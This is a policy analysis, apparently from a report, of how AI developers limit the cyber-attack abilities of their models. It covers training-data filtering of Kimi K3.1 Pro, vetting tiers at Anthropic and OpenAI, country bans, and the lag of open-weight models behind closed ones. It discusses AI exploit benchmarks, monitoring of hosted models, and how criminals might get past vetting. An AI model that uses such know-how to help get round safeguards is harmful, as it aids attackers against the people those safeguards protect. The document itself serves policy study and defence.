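The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is valuable because they differ mainly in the removed material. Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. This could matter a lot in a long attack. If an attack needed five exploits in a row, and each succeeded independently at these rates, the unfiltered model would complete it 61% of the time and the published one 35%. (Real attackers can try again or choose another flaw, so the true difference is probably smaller.)

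But filtering removed only about a sixth of the model's gain. Without it, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, and filtering reduced that rise by 9.5 points. Maier concludes that the capability came as a by-product of training on broad coding data. Exploiting a flaw does take skills that any good programmer needs, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why a program crashed. Maier also writes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but that is generous to the company, which had included security tasks in the training.

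*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot wants to avoid publishing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. The company justified releasing K3.1 Pro partly by noting that it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

That is a weak standard because it lets developers publish models with more hacking skill as the frontier rises. It is better to compare a release with models that people can already download, since closed ones come with monitoring. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher than the published K3.1 Pro, so on this test the release gave attackers little new. The unfiltered version would have raised the best of these open scores by almost five points.

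The figures also don't account for retraining. The 81% applies only to K3.1 Pro as Moonshot published it, and a skilled group could retrain the model on hacking material. Restoring a missing skill takes data, chips and expertise, so it is harder than removing a model's refusals, but this test doesn't show how much harder.

The figures also do not show what defenders lost. Moonshot argued that open weights help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, and the removed material might have helped with that too. A nurse who wants a letter drafted loses nothing from the filter, but the volunteers who maintain her patient-records software may lose some help.

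Breaking into a whole network takes more than exploiting one flaw. British and American government testers had K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to results published by NIST, the American standards agency. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, which supports Moonshot's decision to work on the skill itself. The British testers still described the growing hacking ability of open models as a "persistent and irreversible" risk, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

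### Describing the attacker before release

Whether a score of 81% is too dangerous depends on who is attacking. The hint and the source code make Moonshot's test easier than many real attacks, but the limit of three attempts makes it harder than an attack by a group that can keep trying. Zhang argues that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, so nobody can tell which attackers a test result applies to.

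Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Each attribute has several levels, based on research into terrorism, biological weapons and cybercrime. The invented descriptions below show how two attackers might differ.

| Attribute | Lone beginner | Ransomware group |
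|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can install a program | Can retrain a model |
| Knowledge of the field | Has read some forum posts | Has broken into many networks |
| Organisational capacity | Works alone | Ten people with separate jobs |
| Operational infrastructure | One laptop | Rented servers and stolen accounts |
| Money | $200 | $500,000 |
| Time horizon | A weekend | A year |

The developer writes these descriptions before it tests the model. Zhang compares this to medical researchers publishing their analysis plan before a trial starts. Writing them first stops a developer from seeing a worrying result and then deciding that no realistic attacker would have that much time.

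Next the developer chooses tests that fit each description. For the lone beginner, it could give novices a weekend to attack a practice network, half with the model and half without, and compare the results. For the ransomware group, it would remove the model's refusals, retrain it on hacking material and give it many attempts.

The developer then asks how each form of release changes what the attacker can do. If the developer hosts the model, the ransomware group cannot retrain it freely and has to keep replacing banned accounts. If the developer publishes the weights, the group can do everything that was done in the test. The beginner can run a small model at home, but a model the size of K3.1 Pro is too large for a laptop and has to be rented from a host that may monitor its use. If the ransomware group could do serious damage with the weights but not with hosted access, the developer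 should keep hosting the model, or filter the training data and repeat the tests.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in 2025 shows why developers still need judgement. Zhang reports that the open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology questions, and that other open models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights could add new biological risk, but still published them. The decision depended on how large the added risk was and how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept, and a description of the attacker cannot settle the second question. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that the available tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

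The taxonomy covers hacking and weapons of mass destruction but not fraud or sexual images of children, although offenders' use of open image models is the best-documented misuse of published weights. The six attributes also omit the chance of arrest and the victims' ability to recover, so a developer would have to add both.

Several of Zhang's attributes also describe honest users. A release that requires expensive chips and engineers shuts out a clinic as well as a novice attacker working alone, but a ransomware group can still use it.

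### The options compared

A developer can combine several forms of release. It could publish a small filtered model that the clinic can run on a laptop, host a stronger one with safeguards for the public, and give vetted security firms a fuller version to protect banks that have no specialists. Moonshot could do something similar by keeping the unfiltered K3.1 Pro on its own servers for vetted defenders. Filtering the weights and vetting users work well together, because defenders who need a capability removed from the published model can apply to use it in the hosted one.

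| Form of release | Cost to the user | Offline use | Local languages | Privacy | Recall | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with safeguards | Low fee per request, and a card | No | Depend on the developer, unless it offers retraining | The developer receives every request | Yes | Yes |
| One model in two versions | Fee per request, plus the work of vetting for the fuller version | No | As for hosted access | The developer may keep vetted users' requests for longer | Yes, for either version | Yes |
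| Managed service | Higher fee per job, but no need for specialists | Only for the finished results | Depend on the staff | The client hands over its software or data | Yes | Yes, because staff see every job |
| Downloadable weights | No fee for the weights, but chips or a hosting company for large models | Yes, if the model fits the user's computer | Users can retrain the model | Complete on the user's own computer | No | None, except by hosting companies |
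| Downloadable weights, filtered | As for other downloadable weights | As for other downloadable weights | Users can retrain the model | Complete on the user's own computer | No, but less of the dangerous skill is in circulation | None, except by hosting companies |

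## Deciding who is admitted, and on what proof

A developer that keeps the fuller version of a model for vetted users has to judge applicants it has never met, mostly from documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their rules for judging cybersecurity applicants. An honest applicant can still be rejected because it lacks records the developer can check or works in a country the developer distrusts.

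### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with an older scheme that had loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that the new Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. All three include Mythos. They differ in the work that Anthropic lets people do with it, and therefore in how much proof Anthropic wants. The details come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its guide for applicants. (A red team plays the attacker, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Security firms also call this penetration testing.)

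| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced weekly | Login that resists phishing; weekly keys; company accounts and devices; limits on outgoing network traffic; background checks | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
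| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals can get only Defense access. For the three volunteers who maintain the clinic's patient-records software, that is still a big improvement on Glasswing, whose members Anthropic selected. Each volunteer can now apply alone, with a paid account and an identity document.

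A firm that attacks systems for a living has more to do. Suppose six people in Kampala test the security of Ugandan banks. They would apply for Red Team access, and the process would go roughly like this:

1. The firm opens a paid Enterprise or API account, and one of its administrators applies on behalf of everyone.
2. The administrator shows an original passport or identity card and may have to take a live selfie. The firm gives its legal name, address and business registration number.
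3. The firm describes its work and declares that it has the security controls in the table.
4. The firm proves that it really does this work. A recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, is enough. So is full membership of FIRST, a worldwide association of incident response teams, or an accreditation such as CREST.
5. Anthropic reviews the application. If the firm qualifies for Defense access, it gets that while it waits.
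6. Once approved, the firm applies again for permission to use the model on its clients' systems, because its Red Team access covers only its own.

Anthropic lets a small firm with none of the proofs in step 4 show instead that it registered at least a year ago, advertises its testing services publicly, and has at least two testers with recognised certificates. The firm also needs a redacted test report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A competent firm in Kampala could probably meet these requirements, though the certificates cost money.

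Checking the evidence may be harder than collecting it. Anthropic prefers proof that its reviewers can look up in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A firm whose local business registry isn't online can upload the full document, but a reviewer then has to judge a scanned certificate from an unfamiliar office. The name on the evidence must also match the name on the application, which causes problems for applicants whose passport and company papers spell it differently.

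Evidence of this kind is a more reliable sign that a firm belongs to the international security industry than that it is honest. A patient criminal group could register a company, wait a year, hire two certified testers and get a friend to write the client reference. A beginner with only a few days to spare would not qualify. The checks therefore work best against attackers with the least time and money, but they are also hardest to pass for honest applicants who are short of both.

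The security controls have a better justification, since a thief who steals an approved account skips the vetting. Bissa Scanner collected customers' access keys, and a key that expires within a week is much less useful to such a thief. But applicants themselves declare whether they have the controls, which puts firms that cannot afford managed devices and honestly say so at a disadvantage to those that lie.

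Firms admitted early keep their advantage. Glasswing's members move into the Specialized tier without new approval for the current models, while newcomers must go through an in-depth review by Anthropic and the US government that has no target date.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) set out the programme's principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Daybreak has two levels, Blue and Red. At Blue, OpenAI's models refuse less often when an approved user does defensive work such as analysing malware or checking a patch. At Red, organisations can also do authorised attack work and use models specialised for hacking, the newest of which needs a further approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

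Blue users get looser safeguards only on some of OpenAI's models. In November 2026 these included GPT-6 Sol, but the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards for everyone below Red. OpenAI says it is working on extending looser safeguards on Astra to Blue users. At Anthropic, an individual with Defense access gets the latest Mythos, so the volunteer maintainers are better off with Anthropic on this point.

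Individuals must be at least 18, pay for a plan and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI checks for the plan and the key before it checks identity. So a maintainer in Lusaka has to pay for the plan and find a compatible key before learning whether OpenAI will accept her passport, and even if it does, OpenAI doesn't promise to approve her. Checking identity first would cost the company little and would save rejected applicants the money.

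When deciding whom to admit, OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion favours maintainers of widely used software and large security companies over a regional bank that would only defend itself. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves the bank without access. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract alone will not secure access.

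OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its form for organisations, that its vetting checks will not prevent all misuse, and says that they work together with its other safeguards.

### When the problem is the country

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explained why Anthropic might turn an organisation away. It gave five grounds, and one could be enough:

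- The organisation's main business is something other than defence.
- Anthropic cannot confirm who the organisation is or what it does.
- The organisation works in a risky environment. Anthropic considers the law and regulation there, the risk that someone diverts the capability, and "the risk that access could be compelled".
- The organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, who might repurpose the capability or pass it on.
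- The organisation has applied for a tier with higher requirements than it can meet.

An honest applicant can address most of these grounds by sending better documents or settling for a lower tier, but it cannot change its country's courts. The environment ground therefore deserves a closer look, and its three parts are quite different risks.

*Law and regulation* matter because an employee who misuses the model in a country with weak courts will probably go unpunished. That increases the harm each offender does, but it doesn't mean that any particular applicant will misuse the model. Weak courts are therefore a reason to ask for more proof, but not to refuse a bank that has provided it.

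*Diversion* happens when, for example, an employee sells a login or lends it to a cousin. The risk depends on the firm at least as much as on the country. Anthropic's limits on users, keys and devices already reduce it, so if a firm in Kampala meets them all, marking it down for diversion because of its location comes close to counting the same risk twice.

*Compelled access* is the strongest of the three reasons because it applies even to honest users. If a security service officer orders a bank's engineer to log in and no judge will intervene, the engineer will comply. Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies for this reason in 2025, regardless of what their staff wanted.

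The phrase "weak courts" covers two nearly opposite situations. In one country, the courts have a ten-year backlog and the government struggles to collect taxes. Fraudsters go free there, but the state may not have the staff to commandeer a bank's AI account. In another, the courts convict criminals quickly and never rule against the government. That country may have excellent police, and compelled access is the bigger danger there. A reviewer who relied on a general rule-of-law score would mark down both countries for the same reason.

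The risk of compulsion also depends on what an official would gain from it. A bank with an account could not hand over the model's weights. It could only let the official use a hosted model, which Anthropic monitors and can switch off. If the bank had Defense access, the official might learn more from the bank's own list of unrepaired flaws than from the model. If it had Red Team access, the official could have the model write attack tools until Anthropic noticed. The risk of compulsion is therefore a good reason for caution at the upper tiers, but it does little to justify refusing a bank at the lowest.

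Caution about an applicant's customers also falls heavily on small countries, where the government may be the main buyer of security work. Nearly all the African agencies that INTERPOL surveyed lacked enough forensic tools, and a local firm that mainly does forensic work for them would meet extra caution. Anthropic has a reason to be cautious, since a model that helps the police examine a fraudster's phone could also help them break into a journalist's. OpenAI seems more relaxed, as TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that Daybreak's users include defence organisations and law enforcement agencies.

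By early December, Anthropic's guide no longer listed the five grounds. Anthropic told refused applicants they could reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence or changed circumstances, but a bank refused because of its country's courts will have little new to report by then.

### A screening example

Poor records can do as much damage as distrust of a country. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have 1,000 organisations applying, of which 10 are malicious, and reviewers catch 8 of those 10. The first country has good registries, and reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants. In the second, many honest applicants cannot prove who they are, and reviewers wrongly refuse 40% of all honest applicants.

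| | Good records | Thin records |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 990 | 990 |
| Honest applicants refused | about 50 | 396 |
| Malicious applicants refused | 8 | 8 |
| Honest refusals for each malicious applicant stopped | about 6 | about 50 |

Fifty honest refusals for each attacker stopped may sound indefensible, but it depends on the tool. Let *h* be the harm that a malicious applicant would do with access and *g* the benefit to an honest one. Compared with admitting everybody, the vetting in the country with thin records does more good than harm if

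$$8h > 396g$$

or, roughly, if a malicious applicant would do more than 50 times as much harm as an honest one would do good. For a tool that writes working exploits, that may well be true. For help with analysing malware, it is much less likely.

The stronger objection is that reviewers refuse 346 more honest applicants in the country with thin records than in the other, without stopping any more attackers. (In reality they might stop fewer, because forged papers are harder to spot where genuine ones are poor.) Applicants in the two countries are equally honest, so a developer who could read the thinner records properly would admit those 346 people without admitting more attackers.

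The result is sensitive to how many applicants are malicious. If 100 were malicious and reviewers caught 80, they would also refuse 360 of the 900 honest applicants, or 4.5 for each attacker stopped. A developer can get some idea of the true share by counting how many admitted users it later has to ban.

### Getting honest applicants back in

One remedy is to let someone who knows the applicants vouch for them. Many countries have a national computer emergency response team, which collects reports of attacks and warns local organisations. Its staff may have worked with a bank's engineers for years. Anthropic already accepts a similar form of vouching through FIRST, whose existing members sponsor the teams that join.

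Suppose the national team in the country with thin records vouches for 250 of the 396 honest applicants whom reviewers refused and, by mistake, for one of the 8 attackers they stopped. Honest refusals fall to 146, and the number of attackers stopped falls to 7. The developer has admitted 250 more defenders and one more attacker, whose account it can still close. This is worthwhile unless the attacker would do more harm than the 250 defenders would do good.

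Vouching works less well where a government could compel access, because the national response team is often part of that government. Nigeria's, for example, belongs to the Office of the National Security Adviser. Officials could also favour their friends' companies or charge for a recommendation. A regional body such as AfricaCERT, an association of African response teams, depends less on any one government but will know fewer firms personally. Whoever vouches should have something to lose, so the developer can give less weight to their later recommendations if users they recommended turn out to be criminals.

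Associations within an industry or a branch of government could do the same job. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced subsidised access for essential services and a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps American state and local governments defend their systems. An association like that already knows its members and which of them run water plants. Water plants in countries without such an association would have no one to vouch for them.

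Managed services reduce what an applicant has to prove. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when users deal with the model directly and can steer it towards harm, and much lower when they receive only a finished product such as a patch. A bank using such a service has to show that it owns its software, which is easier than showing that it deserves an account. The bank also has no login for an official to seize, though an official could still demand the service's report.

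The firm providing the service does need vetting, and the six people in Kampala could be most useful in that role. If Anthropic approves only firms in rich countries, Ugandan banks will pay foreign prices and the Kampala firm will lose its clients. OpenAI directs firms that serve customers to a separate partner programme, where it says its own engineers help approved partners build the product. A small firm may find this programme harder to get into than a vetting scheme, because OpenAI has to want to work with the firm.

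A university or software foundation with good paperwork could also act as sponsor, holding the approval and giving accounts to people who could never get approved alone. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of Defense users in an organisation, so a foundation could cover dozens of volunteers who work on its own programs. It could not simply lend accounts to an unrelated bank, because work for outsiders needs separate approval. Sponsored users also depend on their sponsor. A volunteer who falls out with the foundation loses access to the model, and a cautious university lawyer may decide that sponsoring people isn't worth the risk.

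Some wrongly refused applicants need only a reason and a second look. In July 2026, in the appeals section of *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which covered the older scheme, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake and linked to a form for reporting them. The December guide has no appeals section and only advises applicants to reapply. Reapplying is quick, and Anthropic now aims to decide Defense applications within two days, but an applicant who doesn't know what went wrong may send the same weak evidence again.

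A developer can give its reason for refusing an applicant without revealing how it reached that decision. The usual objection is that attackers will learn how to pass, and they will learn something, but honest applicants can also use the reason to decide what to do next. A firm told "We could not confirm your registration" can send the registry extract. A bank told "We have concerns about compelled access" can look for a managed service instead of wasting another month.

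Appeals are also cheap. In the country with thin records, reviewers turned away 404 applicants. If a second reviewer spent an hour on each at $100 an hour, the total would be $40,400. If half of the honest applicants then got in, the developer would have spent about $204 for each one admitted. The 8 attackers can appeal too, so the second reviewer should require new evidence and not just reread the old file.

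Finally, developers could publish what share of applicants they admit from each country. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, but that total doesn't show who failed or where. In the invented example, the developer would report admitting 94% of applicants in one country and 60% in the other, and outsiders could ask why the rates differ.

Admission rates alone cannot show whether countries are treated fairly. A low rate may reflect thin records, more attackers or more applications for the top tier, and three applicants from Burundi are too few to draw conclusions from. People who expect a refusal may not apply, so a country can look well treated because only its best-connected firms tried. A developer could settle much of this by thoroughly investigating a random sample of refusals in each region, with local help, to see how many were mistakes.

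### Country lists against individual vetting

A developer can avoid most of this work by listing the countries it will serve. A list is quick and inexpensive, and applicants can see whether their country is eligible. It also deals with compelled access better than vetting does, since no interview can establish what an engineer will do if officials demand access two years later.

A ban on the country with thin records would shut out all 1,000 applicants, 990 of them honest. If half of the 10 attackers get around the ban, it stops 5. That is 198 honest applicants refused for each attacker stopped, about four times as many as under the clumsy vetting.

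Businesses get around lists too, not only attackers. Osawa reports in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Chinese businesses, including large technology companies, had been using Claude despite the ban on China, and that Anthropic's new demand for photo identification and selfies from some customers may end this. A developer can use a passport to confirm that a Kampala engineer is who she says she is, or to find out where she comes from and refuse her.

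Listing people by nationality is harder still. The American order of June 2026 shut out every Fable 5 customer, Americans included, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers as well as developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of people using AI. A company with foreign engineers might find it simpler to keep them off the best models.

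Governments and developers also draw up lists of whom to admit. OpenAI runs a version of trusted access for governments, and DigitalToday reported in May 2026 that South Korea and Japan had joined the United States and Canada as partners. All four countries are rich, and Canada, South Korea and Japan are American allies. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* relays a Reuters report that leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had discussed a "trusted-partner framework" for access to advanced American models. If access required joining such a framework, a Ugandan bank's chances would depend on its government's relations with Washington, which the bank cannot influence.

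A list of excluded countries makes most sense for states that routinely force companies to work for them. Weak police and poor registries don't justify listing a country, because a developer can respond with more checks, someone local to vouch for the applicant, or a managed service. Even Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies is partly meant for other purposes, such as stopping rivals from using Claude's answers to train their own models.

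### Regulators instead of developers

In all these schemes the developer decides who gets access, sometimes with the US government. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, published in the autumn of 2026, proposes that public bodies decide instead. It sorts AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use AI for Learning, even anonymously, and its weights would be published. AI for Exploration would serve research and business, with registration and monitoring that tighten as the systems get stronger. Full-Scale Frontier AI would go only to vetted organisations, and developers would not publish its weights.

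A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 on four scales and assign it the highest score:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

Here *C* stands for capability, *A* for autonomy (how much the system does without a person's approval) and *D* for the seriousness of the field where people use it. *S* combines the developer's declared purpose with the system's safety record. A small model that runs a town's water pumps might score 1 for capability and 3 for its field, which would put it in the top tier. Declaring a powerful system "educational" would not lower its tier.

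This rule could be much stricter than current practice. Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, so a regulator who scored it on capability would put it in the top tier, and a nurse who uses it to draft letters would have to belong to a vetted organisation. A regulator might treat the public version as a weaker system because of its safeguards, but the proposal does not specify this.

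*MAIAM* also leaves the hardest part of admission unresolved. Its tiers depend on what the system is for and what it can do. Access to the top tier would then depend on factors including the applicant's legitimate need and sense of responsibility, but *MAIAM* does not specify what proof of these would be enough. The Kampala firm would still need evidence that a reviewer would believe.

Regulators might be better placed to check an applicant's evidence. A Ugandan official can read a Ugandan company record and phone the office that issued it. In many countries people can also challenge a regulator's decision in court, whereas rejected applicants cannot easily do the same with Anthropic's decisions. *MAIAM* recommends that national AI safety institutes run the system and that an international standards body publish common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for the internet's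 technical standards.

The plan needs institutions that many poorer countries lack, and the proposal acknowledges that it depends on regulators coordinating across borders. Where courts never rule against the government, a national regulator is part of the problem of compelled access, and an American developer would have good reason to doubt its word. If only a few rich countries had regulators that others trusted, a bank in Kampala would have to apply to an office in London or Washington, with the same papers that Anthropic's reviewers found hard to check.

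## Deciding when to widen or withdraw access

Decisions about who gets access go out of date because developers release new models every few weeks and criminals get better tools. A good reason for refusing a bank access in April may be a poor one by September, so developers need to decide separately when to change access and revisit that decision regularly. The timing depends heavily on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in one that anyone can download. Once criminals can download an equally good model, refusing honest users the closed one prevents much less harm.

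### How far open models are behind

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

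AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest suit someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI paired each open model with a closed one that had a similar success rate, and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

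AISI also had the models attack the simulated company network on which it later tested Kimi K3. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, so it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model can stall when it loses track of a long plan, not only when it lacks hacking skill.

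The lag used to be longer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI's unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agrees with the newer figure, having also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. In general ability, though, GLM-5.2 only matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

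AISI's comparison includes closed models only up to February 2026, so it leaves out the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match that jump. Kimi K3 did not match it in July. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, the best closed models ran arbitrary code on the target in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 never did, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), although its overall score of 32% beat GLM-5.2's 24%.

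Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that open models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after Anthropic announced that model. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's estimate is similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

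| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

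The last row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days between a public closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open model's weights with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release. So a bank whose regulator forbids Chinese models would have waited almost four months longer for a substitute, relative to the frontier, than a criminal who can use any model.

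All these figures count from a closed model's release, though the company may have had the capability privately for some time before then. They also don't account for price. According to AISI, on tasks that both models solved every time, the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices and the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. An attacker who waits for the open model would therefore pay less than half as much for the same work on those tasks.

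### How long an exclusion pays

This example uses invented numbers to show how the lag before an equally capable open model appears affects a decision. Suppose a developer excludes a group of users for 12 months, and the open model appears after 5. The group loses 2 units of benefit a month. Exclusion prevents 3 units of misuse a month for the first 5 months and none after that, because criminals switch to the open model.

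The exclusion causes 24 units of harm and prevents 15, so it does more harm than good. It would have broken even at 7.5 months, when the harm it caused reached 15 units.

Now suppose the excluded group can use the open model too, so that each later month costs it only 0.5 units. The first 5 months cost 10 units and the other 7 cost 3.5, or 13.5 in all. The exclusion now does slightly more good than harm. In general, if the exclusion lasts *T* months and the open model arrives after *L* months, where *T* is at least *L*, the net benefit is

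$$B = (m - c)L - c'(T - L)$$

Here *m* is the misuse prevented each month before the open model arrives, *c* is the group's monthly loss before then, and *c′* is its monthly loss afterwards.

| Length of exclusion | Net benefit if the group cannot use the open model | Net benefit if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | +5 | +5 |
| 7.5 months | 0 | +3.75 |
| 12 months | −9 | +1.5 |
| 15 months | −15 | 0 |

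In both columns, the best time to stop excluding the group is month 5. A developer that continues until the break-even point loses everything it gained from the exclusion, so breaking even is a bad target.

How much a group loses from a 12-month exclusion depends heavily on whether it can use the open model. A security firm with its own servers can, so it loses little. Three volunteers with laptops may not be able to, and for them the exclusion is a clear loss. A single end date for everyone will therefore be hardest on the groups with the least equipment.

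The result also depends on whether the criminals switch to the open model. If half of them lack the skill or the chips to run it, the exclusion goes on preventing 1.5 units a month, and the total prevented rises from 15 to 25.5, just more than the 24 lost through it. The low prices that AISI found make such barriers less likely, at least for organised groups.

The lag matters just as much. A 12-month exclusion of people who cannot use the open model breaks even only if the lag is 8 months. At AISI's four to seven months, the exclusion prevents 12 to 21 units, which is a net loss across the whole range. At the 6 to 10 months AISI measured in 2025, it could have been a net gain or a net loss, so a developer that copied last year's schedule could now be making a mistake. If the group can use the open model, a lag of 4 months is enough.

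Finally, even a short exclusion does more harm than it prevents if it stops only 1.5 units of misuse each month while harming the excluded group by 2. The example also assumes that the harm to the group stays constant, but a software maintainer loses most after attackers get a comparable model. If the harm doubled to 4 units a month after month 5, it would total 38 units over the 12 months.

### Using the delay to prepare

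Delay also gives people time to strengthen their defences, which the example leaves out. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the best ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner points out that training the best model of the day gets more expensive each year, while reproducing a given level of ability gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later another company said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government could perhaps keep track of the few companies able to train the largest models. But to stop anyone from getting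 a model with one particular skill, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it would have to monitor more and smaller developers each year, and eventually people with a good gaming computer. Toner concludes that permanent restriction would be intrusive and ineffective, and favours short delays that people use well. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the related point that restriction depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

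Bernardi and colleagues sort the preparations by when they interrupt an attack. For ransomware aimed at a payment system, *avoidance* makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through agreements that let police arrest people abroad. *Defence* makes the attack more likely to fail, as when banks repair flaws and warn one another. *Remedy* limits the damage once an attack succeeds, through backups and a rehearsed repair plan. Much of this needs no AI, since a bank can practise restoring its records with its existing software.

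Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new capabilities, and that testers could lengthen it by getting better at predicting dangerous ones. If testers predict a capability three months before any closed model has it, and open models take five more months to catch up, defenders have eight months to prepare. The buffer could still be too short if AI improves very quickly, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

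### Who can use the time

AISI describes the lag as a window for "cyber defenders with access to the most capable closed systems". A regional bank that the developer turned away has the same number of months as JPMorgan Chase but can do much less with them because it lacks that access.

The bank can still benefit indirectly. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and some of the repaired programs will be ones the bank uses. But someone at the bank has to test and install each repair. Suppose 150 repairs arrive at once. A large bank that installs 30 a week finishes in five weeks, while a small one with a single specialist installs 4 a week and needs almost nine months. If an equally capable open model appears after five months, the small bank still has more than 60 known flaws in its systems.

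Publishing a fix can make things worse for people who haven't installed it, because it reveals where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could attack six successive versions of Firefox by using fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. Firefox now updates every week, but an old server at a bank or hospital may wait months for a fix. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* said that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

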